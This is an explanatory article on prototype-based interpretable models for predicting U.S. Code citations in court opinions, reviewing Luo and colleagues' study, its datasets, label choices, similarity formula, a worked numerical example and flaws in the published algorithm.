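# Prototype-based explanations for legal citation and provision prediction

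## What citation prediction is and what a prototype is meant to explain

Legal citation prediction means working out which authorities a passage of legal text should cite. An authority may be a provision (a piece of written law, such as a section of the United States Code) or a precedent (an earlier court decision that a later one relies on). Some models make this prediction by comparing the passage with stored examples, or prototypes, and then show those examples to the user as the explanation. A lawyer who gets a suggested statute should then be able to see which earlier passages led the model to suggest it. Much of the research on prototypes concerns whether the examples shown really are the basis of the suggestion.

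Lawyers cite because a bare statement of what the law is carries little weight. Martin (2013), in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, describes citation as a compact language that lets a reader identify an authority, find it and decide whether to look it up. For example, "Cmty. for Creative Nonviolence v. Reid, 490 U.S. 730 (1989)" gives the parties, the court, the year, and the volume and page where the opinion begins. A guide from the Claremont Colleges Library adds that a citation conveys how much weight the authority has, and whether it supports the point directly or only by implication. Rule 28 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, reprinted by the website CustomsMobile, also requires an appellant's argument to cite the authorities it relies on, and the DC Courts (2019) publish almost the same wording for appeals in the District of Columbia. Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues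 (2023), in *Prototype-Based Interpretability for Legal Citation Prediction*, point out that judges may reject an argument that cites nothing, and that a lawyer who bases an appeal on such an argument risks sanctions.

Luo and colleagues see two uses for a model that suggests citations. It could list relevant authorities while a lawyer drafts a memo or a judge drafts an opinion, or it could improve search inside commercial databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. Both uses require a trained reader who can reject bad suggestions. Luo and colleagues expect such a tool to be of very little use, and possibly harmful, to people who represent themselves in court, since a layperson may not be able to turn the facts of a dispute into a legal question. Some appellate lawyers worry that search by similarity finds the obvious cases and misses the obscure one that would win the appeal. Luo and colleagues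 accept that their method has this weakness.

### Citations, applicable statutes and judgments

Citation prediction is easy to confuse with two related tasks. Suppose a woman sues a city after a police officer arrests her without cause. A model for statute identification takes the facts of the arrest as input and lists the relevant statutes. A model for judgment prediction uses the same facts to predict how the case ends. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024), for instance, defines its task as predicting from the facts whether someone has breached a particular law.

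A citation model takes a legal argument as input and predicts what it will cite. One paragraph of the woman's filings may ask the court to move the case to another district, which calls for 28 U.S.C. § 1404, and another may ask the city to pay her lawyer, which calls for 42 U.S.C. § 1988. The facts of the arrest wouldn't lead a reader to either provision. The citation also doesn't show who wins, since both sides can cite the same section. Luo and colleagues criticise earlier work for predicting citations from facts alone. They argue that lawyers frame the legal issue first and then choose citations to strengthen their position. They also expect some people to mistake predicted citations for a predicted ruling, which they consider a misuse of the system.

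An explanation of a predicted citation should account for why this authority belongs with this stretch of argument. That is a smaller task than explaining a predicted judgment, which should account for why a court would find a breach.

### How a model represents a passage, and how researchers score it

The model starts with an encoder, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. One can treat the embedding as a point in a space with several hundred dimensions, and training moves the points so that passages with the same citation tend to lie near one another. A passage can cite several provisions, so the task is multi-label classification, in which the model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each provision on its list. In the US court opinions that Luo and colleagues collected, an opinion cites about three provisions of the U.S. Code on average.

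Researchers usually score such models with F1, which penalises both wrong suggestions and missed citations. The formula is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct suggestions, FP the number of wrong suggestions and FN the number of missed citations. For example, eight of nine passages might cite 42 U.S.C. § 1983, the statute under which people sue state and local officials for violating their rights, and two might cite § 1404, with one passage citing both. If a model suggests § 1983 for exactly the right eight passages and never suggests § 1404, its F1 is 1 for § 1983 and 0 for § 1404. Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight for each provision, giving 0.5. Micro-F1 pools the individual decisions first (eight correct, none wrong, two missed), giving 16/18, or about 0.89.

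That gap matters in law because a few provisions attract most of the citations. In the same collection of opinions, the most cited section appears more than twice as often as the second most cited. A model can therefore have a good micro-F1 and still fail on every rare provision, which is probably where a lawyer most wants help.

### Where prototypes come from

Prototypes entered neural networks as a way to learn from very little data, not to explain predictions. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) describes a network that recognises a new class from a handful of examples. The network encodes the examples and averages their embeddings to get the class's prototype. A new item most probably belongs to the class with the nearest prototype, because the probability of class k is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance from the item's embedding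 to the prototype of k. On a standard image test with five candidate classes and five examples of each, the method reached 68.2% accuracy, against 60.6% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison.

An average of five embeddings does not correspond to an actual picture, so it cannot be shown to a user. But Snell and colleagues also handled classes with no examples, by encoding a description of each class and using that as the prototype. The legal counterpart is a provision prototype, made by encoding the text of the statute.

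Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to explanation in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Their network for handwritten digits learns 15 prototypes, and training pulls each one close to the embedding of a real training image. The network classifies a new digit using only its distances to those prototypes, and a decoder draws each prototype as a picture. A user can then see that the network labelled an image "3" because it lies near a typical 3. Accuracy was 99.22%, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of the same general kind, though handwritten digits are an easy test.

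The phrase "this looks like that" comes from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which compares parts of images instead of whole ones. Given a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the network computes a similarity score for each prototype, which rises as some patch of the photograph gets closer to that prototype. In the paper's example, the prototype for a clay-colored sparrow's head scores 3.954 and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. The network multiplies each score by a class weight, which sets how much the prototype counts for or against a given species. The product is the prototype's contribution, and the network adds up these contributions. Chen and colleagues also dropped the decoder. During training, they replaced each learned prototype with the embedding of the nearest real patch from the same species, a step called projection, so that the picture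 displayed shows the same patch whose embedding is used in the calculation.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the models that followed, gives three reasons why researchers regard this design as interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold by construction, but the third is an empirical claim that researchers have to check for each model and dataset.

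Researchers then applied prototype networks to text. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a prototype network to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles and explained each decision with the training sentences closest to the most influential prototypes. Its macro-F1 was 0.75, the same as that of the same kind of language model without prototypes. A year later, Luo and colleagues built what they describe as the first prototype network for a legal task. It uses both provision prototypes and precedent prototypes, and the latter come from training passages that cite the same provision. The term "precedent" is used loosely, since such a passage need not come from a binding decision.

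### The case for building the explanation in

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and co-author of both the digit network and the bird network, has made the best-known argument for designs of this type. The alternative is to train an opaque model and then fit an explanation to it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation is a second model that approximates the first. If it matched the first model everywhere, the first model would be unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a user can't tell which explanations fall in the other 10%.

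Even a model that agrees with a black box on every output may not explain it, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS quite possibly doesn't depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She proposes constraining the model itself so that it provides its own explanation, and argues that this often doesn't reduce accuracy. For example, a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed policy, which would bar anyone from using a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they first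 prove that no interpretable model comes close to its accuracy.

Rudin's argument applies only partly to a citation model. The COMPAS comparison involves a few meaningful variables, whereas a legal passage goes through an encoder with roughly 110 million parameters before the model compares it with any prototype, and nobody can read those parameters as rules. The argument supports the last step, where readers can see how scores and weights add up, but it gives much less assurance about why the encoder placed two passages close together. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, concede that a prototype network for text is only as interpretable as the language model underneath it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies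 it, and that designs that promise it should face the same tests as explanations produced afterwards. They point to attention weights, which many researchers took as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them.

### Faithful, plausible, legally justified

A lawyer who asks for a transparent citation model may want its explanations to be faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect the computation that produced each suggestion, or plausible, meaning that they convince her. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can convince people even when it is unfaithful and even when the model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so loses some information. Recent work such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also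 separates faithfulness from plausibility and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Or she may want a legal justification for the citation. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, distinguish explaining a decision, which means identifying the factors that led to it, from justifying it, which also requires showing why it is right. A legal reason typically appeals to a rule broader than the case at hand. A correct answer does not guarantee such a reason. In *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (2024), two legal experts read a language model's explanations for 16 correct answers about civil procedure, and 8 of the explanations did not match the experts' own analysis.

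Suppose the woman from the arrest case has won, and her lawyer is drafting the request for fees. The model correctly suggests § 1988, which lets a court award the winning side in a civil rights suit a reasonable attorney's fee. Beside the suggestion, the screen shows an opinion about a missed filing deadline that mentions § 1988 once, in a list of statutes. Both texts open with the same stock sentence about a pending motion, so the opinion's prototype contributed the most to the score. The display is therefore faithful, but it baffles the lawyer and gives her nothing to put in the brief.

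The display can change while everything else stays the same. If the screen shows an opinion that awarded fees after a very similar arrest, she is convinced at once. But that opinion's prototype added almost nothing to the score, and a higher court later reversed the award, so the display is plausible without explaining the score or giving her sound legal support. The screen might instead show a dispute over prison mail in which the appeals court above her own judge approved exactly the type of fee she is claiming. This is strong legal support, but she skips it because prison mail has nothing to do with arrests. It doesn't explain the score either, which came from other prototypes.

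Plausibility also varies between readers. Luo and colleagues showed three legal experts the text of § 1988 and a real opinion on a request for fees by an association of car manufacturers after a dispute over emission standards. They asked how relevant the provision was on a scale from 1 to 3, and the experts answered 2, 3 and 1. The expert who answered 3 pointed to the lines about attorney's fees, while the one who answered 1 objected that the case was about emission standards. The sample is far too small to measure anything, but it shows that even trained readers can disagree completely about the same match.

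Of the three standards, legal justification is the only one a lawyer can check without knowing anything about the model, by reading the authority and deciding whether it supports her point. Providing that justification also remains her job. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the duty to give reasons works by putting pressure on a human decision-maker, who has to think harder and answer to colleagues and reviewers, and no such pressure acts on a model.

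Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure its plausibility, so a test of faithfulness has to examine the model. Das and colleagues called their explanations for propaganda detection "faithful by design" because the prototypes feed directly into the classification. Koulogeorge and colleagues examined that network and others like it and found that the software chose which prototypes to show by distance alone, ignoring the class weights. They also found that the displayed sentence came from a nearby training example that was not used in the calculation.

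## Choosing the citations to predict and the text the model reads

Each prototype illustrates a citation on the model's list, using text that researchers chose to give the model. A prototype therefore can't illustrate a provision missing from the list or show an argument from a paragraph the researchers cut. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the choice of text also changed accuracy far more than adding prototypes did.

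### Labels taken from the opinions themselves

Luo and colleagues downloaded court opinions that the nonprofit Free Law Project publishes in bulk. The courts range from the Supreme Court to district and municipal courts. They kept every opinion that cites at least one of the 100 most frequently cited provisions of the U.S. Code, which left 175,741 documents. They used 80% for training, 5% for validation and 15% for the final test.

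Luo and colleagues used a search pattern, rather than lawyers, to label each opinion with the U.S. Code citations it contained. They then masked citations to the U.S. Code and to Supreme Court decisions so that the model couldn't read the answer in the text.

This method takes little effort, but a label shows only that the opinion contains the citation. An opinion gets the label § 1983 whether the court relied on that section, rejected a claim under it or mentioned it in passing. A prototype for § 1983 could therefore be an example of any of these uses.

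Courts also apply provisions without naming them. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a French court that refuses to infer bad faith from growing rent arrears. The court is applying article 2274 of the Civil Code, which presumes good faith, but a search for the article's number would miss the decision. Two legally trained annotators judged whether the court was applying the article in 1,015 pairs of passages and articles. They disagreed on 339 pairs, which a third annotator settled. Among the pairs finally judged not to be applications, the best combination of models wrongly accepted 14.3% of the disputed ones and 8.4% of the others. An AI model had preselected pairs that looked like applications, so ordinary passages would probably cause less disagreement.

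Some apparent errors by a model trained on explicit citations may therefore be defensible suggestions. The clearest example of a court applying a provision may also never become that provision's prototype, because the court didn't cite it by number.

Many of the labels are also coarse. Section 1988 covers attorney's fees, expert fees and the question of which law applies, and training gives the model no reason to separate passages that share the label. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested general language models on a finer question, whether the cited page of a court decision supports the sentence that cites it. On court opinions, the models caught at least 94% of the citations that Verma had swapped for an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught between 37% and 61%, and their mistakes came from accepting a page because it was on the right topic. Verma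 did not test prototype networks, and newer models have since overtaken the ones in the study. But a network that compares passages by similarity seems at least as likely to confuse a shared topic with legal support.

### The expert check and the 45-label set

After their first experiments, Luo and colleagues checked whether the examples they could extract would make sense to lawyers. They encoded the training opinions with an encoder they had trained only to predict citations, clustered the embeddings, and picked the opinions closest to the cluster centres. They had not yet added the prototype loss, the part of the training objective that arranges embeddings around prototypes. The ratings therefore apply to examples from an ordinary classifier, not to those of the finished prototype network.

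The three legal experts received four of these opinions in full, along with the text of the provision each one cited, and rated the citation's relevance from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). Their average scores were 1.5, 1 and 2 for § 1988, on attorney's fees, and 1, 1.5 and 2.5 for § 1404, on moving a case to another district. Luo and colleagues report an overall mean of 1.5, but the mean of these scores is 1.58.

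One of the § 1988 opinions, on the car manufacturers' request for fees, received the conflicting ratings of 2, 3 and 1. The expert who answered 2 found the provision somewhat relevant but said they had no expertise in the area and wondered whether the model had seen the whole case. If two of the four opinions cited § 1988, the averages imply that all three experts gave the other one a 1.

In a follow-up interview, the experts attributed their low ratings to the choice of citations. Luo and colleagues had picked the most frequent provisions, and many of those are procedural rules that govern how a case runs and don't support the legal argument itself. Section 1988 clearly covers the manufacturers' request, so the low ratings can hardly mean that the citation was wrong. But a lawyer who has just won a civil rights case can find the section on fees without software. The experts seem to have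 rated both whether the example fitted the provision and whether the provision was worth predicting.

With a legal expert's help, Luo and colleagues then removed the procedural provisions from the 100, and a second expert checked the result and sorted the ambiguous cases. They kept definitions, because arguments build on them, and removed administrative rules such as those on allowing expenses. They counted 15 of the top 20 provisions as procedural, and 55 of the top 100. The remaining 45 became a separate set of labels.

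The diagnosis is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Both provisions in the check were procedural, and Luo and colleagues report no ratings for substantive ones, so nobody knows whether lawyers would find examples from the 45-label set more relevant. Which group a provision belongs to also depends on the task, since § 1404 is central to a motion to transfer a case.

Studies also define "procedural" differently. Verma classified about 70% of the case citations in two collections as substantive. That figure is not directly comparable with 45 in 100, because Verma counted individual citations rather than entries on a list, and separated out those that record the earlier history of the same lawsuit. A citation supporting a point about court procedure could still count as substantive.

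Lawyers can instead choose the labels from the start. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for predicting Indian criminal statutes from the facts of a case. Legal experts chose statutes that were important, appeared in enough documents and were distinct from one another. For instance, they included the section that punishes murder but not the neighbouring section that defines it. The dataset includes only cases in which the court upheld the section, so each example shows the statute being applied, not just mentioned. This rule would be too strict for citation prediction, because a court that rejects a claim still has to cite the statute behind it. The budget also limited the dataset to seven statutes and 1,623 documents.

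### Frequent and rare provisions

The labels remain uneven after procedural provisions are removed. In the full dataset, § 1983 appears 64,524 times in 31,246 opinions, while the fifth most cited provision, 42 U.S.C. § 1981, appears 13,190 times in 6,178 opinions. The ranking also depends on whether one counts citations or opinions. The bankruptcy provision 11 U.S.C. § 523(a) ranks second by citations, but 28 U.S.C. § 1331, on federal jurisdiction, appears in almost twice as many opinions. The 45-label set has the same long tail of rarer provisions.

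Citations to court decisions are just as uneven. *GuRE* (2025) reports that in LePaRD, a collection of quotations from US federal precedents, the most-quoted 1% of passages account for about 16% of the data. In *ECtHR-PCR* (2024), which covers 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, roughly 6,000 have never been cited by another judgment and about 1,700 have been cited exactly once.

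Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SG-LegalCite*, kept the uneven mix of legal areas in their dataset of Singapore judgments because a working system would face the same mix. That is a good reason to test on natural frequencies, but keeping the mix doesn't help a rare provision get good prototypes, because the provision's examples have to come from a small and possibly unusual group of opinions. Luo and colleagues stopped at 100 provisions, which left out the rarest ones, including the obscure authorities that appellate lawyers worry about missing.

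### The text around a citation

The average opinion in the dataset has 1,974 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has more than 120,000. LegalBERT, the encoder that Luo and colleagues chose, accepts at most 512. An opinion often opens with the parties' names and the history of the case, long before the argument that needs the citation, so the simplest solution, using only the first 512 tokens, can miss that argument.

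Luo and colleagues instead kept each sentence that contained a target citation, plus a few sentences on either side. With two on either side, the average input shrinks to 466 tokens. They combined the passages from each opinion into a single input, which can have several labels. A prototype for § 1988 may therefore include sentences that surrounded a citation to § 1983, and a reader would have to work out which sentences relate to which citation.

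The scores below are for LegalBERT with an ordinary classification layer and no prototypes. Each cell gives macro-F1 and then micro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Text the model reads | Top 20 labels | Top 100 labels | 45 non-procedural labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 55.1 / 60.7 | 32.9 / 44.8 | 43.4 / 50.9 |
| Four sentences either side | 66.7 / 68.9 | 50.3 / 58.8 | 68.7 / 73.7 |
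| Two sentences either side | 68.9 / 71.1 | 55.7 / 62.0 | 69.5 / 74.9 |

For the 45 labels, macro-F1 rises from 43.4 to 69.5, the largest gain in the table. Luo and colleagues suggest that substantive citations may depend more on the surrounding argument, or that procedural ones may appear more often near the start of an opinion. The difference between two and four sentences is small for this set and may be noise, since each score comes from a single run. Comparing columns is also risky because each set of labels comes with a different set of documents.

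The gain probably comes more from knowing where the citation is than from reading more text. Luo and colleagues also tried Longformer, which can read 4,096 tokens, enough for an opinion of average length. Its macro-F1 was 56.0 on 20 labels and 33.7 on 100, less than a point above LegalBERT both times. They don't state how many tokens they gave it, but if Longformer read the longer text, seeing most of the opinion helped far less than knowing where the citation was.

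In real use, the citation's position may be unknown. If a lawyer puts the cursor where a citation should go, the tool can build a window around it, but if she asks which authorities her draft is missing, the tool has no position to start from. Even with the cursor in place, she may not have written the next two sentences, which in a finished opinion often explain or apply the authority just cited. The score of 69.5 therefore measures how well the model restores a missing citation to a finished text. Luo and colleagues didn't test a window that stops at the citation, so we don't know how accurate the model would be during drafting.

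Other researchers have set tasks that are closer to drafting. *Context-Aware Legal Citation Recommendation using Deep Learning* (Huang, Low and colleagues, 2021) uses 324,309 decisions of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. Its model reads a stretch of text and predicts the first citation in the next stretch, which it does not see. LePaRD similarly uses up to 300 words before a quotation, according to a comparison by Lee and colleagues, whereas CLERC, another US dataset, uses 150 words on both sides.

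### Recent criticism of how researchers set the task

Feng, Li and Ng (2026), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, complain that most research on predicting judgments concentrates on improving scores on standard datasets. Other recent critics question whether the input contains the right information.

Lee and colleagues argue that facts, surrounding text and whole judgments all omit or obscure the legal principle for which a lawyer cites a case. They used a language model to extract that principle from Singapore judgments and added it to a short summary of the facts. Among 1,000 candidates, their best retrieval model ranked the cited case first 5.9% of the time using the facts alone, 9.6% using the facts and surrounding text, and 24.4% using the facts and the principle.

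However, the principle came from the same paragraph in which the judge cited the case. In a smaller test on 50 cases, a language model had to guess the principle from the facts. The right case then came first 14% of the time, compared with 10% with the facts alone and 36% with the extracted principle. Most of the benefit therefore depends on already knowing why the case is worth citing, much as the window of Luo and colleagues depends on knowing where the citation goes. For prototypes, this suggests that a similar passage may be a poor explanation if the reader still has to work out which principle the two passages share.

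Another criticism is that judges write the text after making the decision the model is meant to predict. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. An automatic audit flagged 200 of 5,000 three-word phrases, such as "claimant failed to", as revealing the result. A model using only those 200 phrases reached a macro-F1 of 56.1, compared with 62.3 for a model using all 5,000 and about 51 for legal experts who read the same summaries. A model retrained without the flagged phrases still scored 61.6. But the audit was rough: a law professor agreed with it on only 53% of a sample of 30 phrases, and some revealing language probably remained.

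Citation prediction has a similar problem. A judge who has already chosen § 1988 tends to write "prevailing party" and "attorney's fee", the statute's own words, and these remain when the citation is masked. Two passages may have similar embeddings because both paraphrase the statute, even if their arguments have little else in common. Such words are legitimate evidence for a citation, unlike a phrase that reveals who won, but a lawyer who hasn't yet found the statute might not use them.

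### Checks before training

Researchers can look for most of these problems cheaply before they build a prototype layer:

- Ask at least two lawyers to mark which provisions they would want a tool to suggest, and record where they disagree. Report scores for procedural and substantive provisions separately, since a good average may come mostly from citations that lawyers already know.
- Compare a sample of the automatic labels with the opinions. Huang and colleagues found about 97,000 different citation strings in their training data and reduced them to 4,287 entries, partly by splitting compound citations and merging variants. They left short forms such as "id." in the text as ordinary words, so the model never had to predict them.
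- Search the masked text for the answer. A pattern that removes "42 U.S.C. § 1983" may leave "a Section 1983 claim" untouched. A simple classifier with readable weights, like the one Watson and colleagues used, will show which phrases matter most.
- Train an ordinary classifier on the text before the citation alone, and see what it suggests at places where the court cited nothing.
- Split the data by date, and keep all passages from one case on the same side of the split. *ECtHR-PCR* uses judgments up to 2014 for training and those from 2018 to 2022 for testing. Removing near-copies matters too, because courts reuse stock paragraphs, and a prototype that matches one of these shows little about the argument.
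- Repeat the expert check with examples for substantive, procedural and rare provisions, and ask separately whether each example fits the provision and whether the suggestion would be useful. If lawyers reject the provision itself, a better prototype won't help.

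## Building the prototype layer and computing a prediction

The prototype layer sits between the encoder and a final layer, which combines the similarity scores into a decision for each provision. Luo and colleagues adapted this design from *ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a network built to classify graphs such as molecular structures. ProtGNN takes its similarity formula from Chen and colleagues' bird classifier.

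### From training passages to prototypes

LegalBERT first encodes every training passage. It reads a special marker followed by the text and produces one vector for the marker and one for each token. Luo and colleagues keep only the marker's vector, which has to represent the whole passage.

Luo and colleagues then take one provision at a time and gather the training passages that cite it. A passage that cites both § 1983 and § 1988 joins both groups. K-means clustering divides each group into five clusters. It picks five starting centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. For § 1988, one cluster might contain disputes over hourly rates and another might contain fee requests after a settlement. But the method doesn't require clusters to follow legal distinctions, so they could instead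 reflect the type of court or a stock opening sentence. Luo and colleagues also tried three clusters and found that five worked better.

A cluster centre is only an average, so the projection step then finds the closest real passage that cites the provision. If that passage is similar enough, its embedding replaces the centre and becomes a precedent prototype. Otherwise, the centre remains the prototype. Chen and colleagues prove for their own network that a correct prediction stays correct after projection if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct class leads by a wide enough margin.

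Luo and colleagues also built the provision prototypes by downloading the text of each provision from Cornell's Legal Information Institute and encoding it with the same encoder. They don't explain how they handled provisions longer than LegalBERT's limit of 512 tokens, such as § 523(a), which has a long list of debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. With five precedent prototypes and one provision prototype for each label, a model with 45 labels would have 270 prototypes.

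The encoder keeps changing during training, so embeddings computed at the start go out of date. Luo and colleagues therefore train for twenty epochs (passes through the training data) and repeat the clustering every five. Between these rounds, a passage's current embedding can drift away from the stored prototype that came from it. They keep the model version with the best macro-F1 on the validation data, but don't say whether they project the prototypes again at that point. Without a final projection, the passage shown to the user may not match the prototype used to compute the prediction.

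Prototype construction and prediction also use different measures of closeness. Clustering and projection use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two embeddings and ranges from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same), while the similarity score uses straight-line distance. The two measures rank passages identically if all embeddings have the same length. Otherwise they can disagree, because two embeddings can point in the same direction but lie far apart if one is much longer.

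### The similarity formula

Let h be the embedding of the new passage, p a prototype, and D the squared distance between them, which is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Luo and colleagues define the similarity score as

s = | log( ‖(D + 1) / (D + ε)‖² ) |

where ε is a small positive constant. The formula is simpler than it looks. The fraction is a single positive number, so the double bars leave it unchanged, and squaring it doubles its logarithm. The outer absolute value has no effect either, because the numerator exceeds the denominator whenever ε is below 1, which makes the logarithm positive. The score is therefore

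s = 2 log( (D + 1) / (D + ε) )

with the natural logarithm. When the prototype is far away, the fraction is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. As the passage approaches the prototype, the denominator shrinks and the score rises. The constant ε prevents division by zero when the two coincide, and so sets the highest possible score. Luo and colleagues give no value for it, but Zhang and colleagues suggest 0.0001, which makes the maximum about 18.4.

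The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. A prototype at a squared distance of 0.2 scores 3.58, while one at 0.001 scores about 13.6. If the new passage and a prototype both contain a stock paragraph that courts copy, that prototype could outweigh several others that share the passage's argument.

The version by Zhang and colleagues lacks the extra square, so its scores are half as large, a difference the final layer can cancel by adjusting its weights. Luo and colleagues describe their change as adding L2 normalization. This could mean scaling every embedding to length 1, but the published formula doesn't include that step. If it did, D could never exceed 4, and even a completely unrelated prototype would score at least 0.45.

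### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lawyer is drafting a request for attorney's fees after a civil rights case, and the model can predict only two provisions, § 1988 (fees) and § 1404 (transfer). Each provision has one precedent prototype and one provision prototype, and ε is 0.0001.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity score | Class weight for § 1988 | Contribution to § 1988 |
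|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage citing § 1988 | 0.2 | 3.58 | 0.5 | 1.79 |
| Text of § 1988 | 1.0 | 1.39 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Passage citing § 1404 | 0.5 | 2.20 | −0.5 | −1.10 |
| Text of § 1404 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the fraction is 1.2 / 0.2001, or about 6. Its logarithm is 1.79, and doubling that gives a score of 3.58. Multiplying the score by the class weight of 0.5 gives a contribution of 1.79. The four contributions add up to about 3.5. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−3.5)), turns this total into a probability of about 0.97, so the model suggests § 1988.

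The passage citing § 1988 is the closest prototype, but the text of the statute contributes more because its class weight is four times as large. An explanation that showed only the closest prototype would leave out the largest part of the score. The passage citing § 1404 is also fairly close, perhaps because it is also a request to the court, and its negative weight counts against § 1988. Negative weights are common in this family of models. Chen and colleagues start training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 for every other class, whereas Zhang and colleagues start with 1 and 0. Luo and colleagues don't report their starting weights.

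The same four similarity scores, with a separate set of weights, also determine whether the model suggests § 1404. If the weights are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, in the order of the table, the total is about −2.2 and the probability about 0.10. Each provision has its own logistic function, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.

Projection can also lower a score in this example. Suppose the § 1988 prototype at 0.2 was a cluster centre, and the nearest real passage lies at 0.4 from the draft. After projection, the prototype's score falls from 3.58 to 2.51 and its contribution from 1.79 to 1.25. The user gets a readable example, and the probability drops only to about 0.95. Projection could change a prediction closer to the cut-off.

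### When a score splits exactly into contributions

The table accounts for the whole score because the final layer only multiplies and adds. If the layer had a constant term, the table could give it its own row. With a hidden layer, the score could not be split by prototype in this way, because the effect of one prototype would depend on the others.

Suppose a hidden unit adds the scores of the two § 1988 prototypes, subtracts 4.5, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is 3.58 + 1.39 − 4.5 = 0.47. Setting either prototype's score to zero reduces the output to zero, so each prototype appears to be responsible for all 0.47. These apparent contributions add up to 0.94, twice the unit's output, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

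Chen and colleagues use one weight matrix with no constant term, and Zhang and colleagues use one fully connected layer, so contributions are well defined in both networks. Luo and colleagues describe their final component less clearly, as a "feed-forward classification head" in the text and "a feedforward layer" in the caption to their diagram. It is probably a single linear layer, given the model they adapted. But "feed-forward" also describes networks with hidden layers, and they use "linear" only for their baseline's classification head. Anyone who wants to display contributions from this model should check the code first.

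Even when a prediction's score splits exactly into contributions, the prototypes may leave much of it unexplained. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built prototypes into language models that predict the next word. At each position, their model approximates its internal state with a similarity-weighted sum of a few prototypes. It keeps the remainder as a residual, and each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the prototypes and the residual. When the residual is large, the prototypes explain little of the prediction, but the user can see how large it is, whereas a hidden layer provides no comparable warning.

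### Two problems in the published description

Two details in the construction algorithm can't be right as printed. One is the line that picks a real passage for each cluster centre, which takes the minimum of cosine similarity. Similarity is highest for the closest passage, so the minimum picks the one least like the centre. For § 1988, that might be an opinion that mentions the section once in a list of statutes. The accompanying text refers to the closest training sample, so Luo and colleagues probably meant to minimise cosine distance, which falls as similarity rises. The conference version has the same line. Following it literally would fill the explanations with outliers. It could also produce duplicate prototypes, because one outlier could be the least similar passage to several centres.

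The projection threshold that Luo and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with their results. It is −1, the lowest possible cosine similarity, so practically every passage would pass and a real passage should replace every centre. Yet they report only one prototype for each citation after ordinary fine-tuning, because the remaining centres did not meet the threshold. A stricter threshold wouldn't explain this either, since the algorithm keeps a centre that fails and uses it as a prototype. Each provision should therefore have five precedent prototypes whatever the threshold is.

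Perhaps the experiments used a different threshold, and the code discards centres that fail it. The observation also seems to concern an encoder trained without the prototype loss. Luo and colleagues don't say how many prototypes the finished model had per citation. So the suggestion of § 1988 might rest on five real passages, on one, or partly on averages that match no document. With only one precedent prototype, the layer couldn't represent the different uses of § 1988 separately. Future studies could report, for each provision, how many centres became real passages and how similar those passages were to the centres.

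### Design choices in other text systems

Researchers working on other kinds of text have built the layer differently. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) predicts diagnoses from hospital admission notes. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) gives each text exactly one label, such as positive or negative for a film review. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is tested mainly on hotel reviews, which often discuss several aspects of a stay. *MD-ProTector* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2026) separates human writing from machine-generated text.

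| System | Prototypes | What the model compares with them | How it reaches a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Up to five passages and one statutory text per provision | The whole input | Final layer, probably linear |
| van Aken and colleagues | One per diagnosis | The words most relevant to that diagnosis | Distance alone, with no class weights |
| Xie and colleagues | Up to several hundred per class | The whole text, with more weight on some words | One linear layer that picks a single class |
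| Nareti and colleagues | Between 4 and 64, shared by all labels | Parts of sentences | Network with hidden layers |
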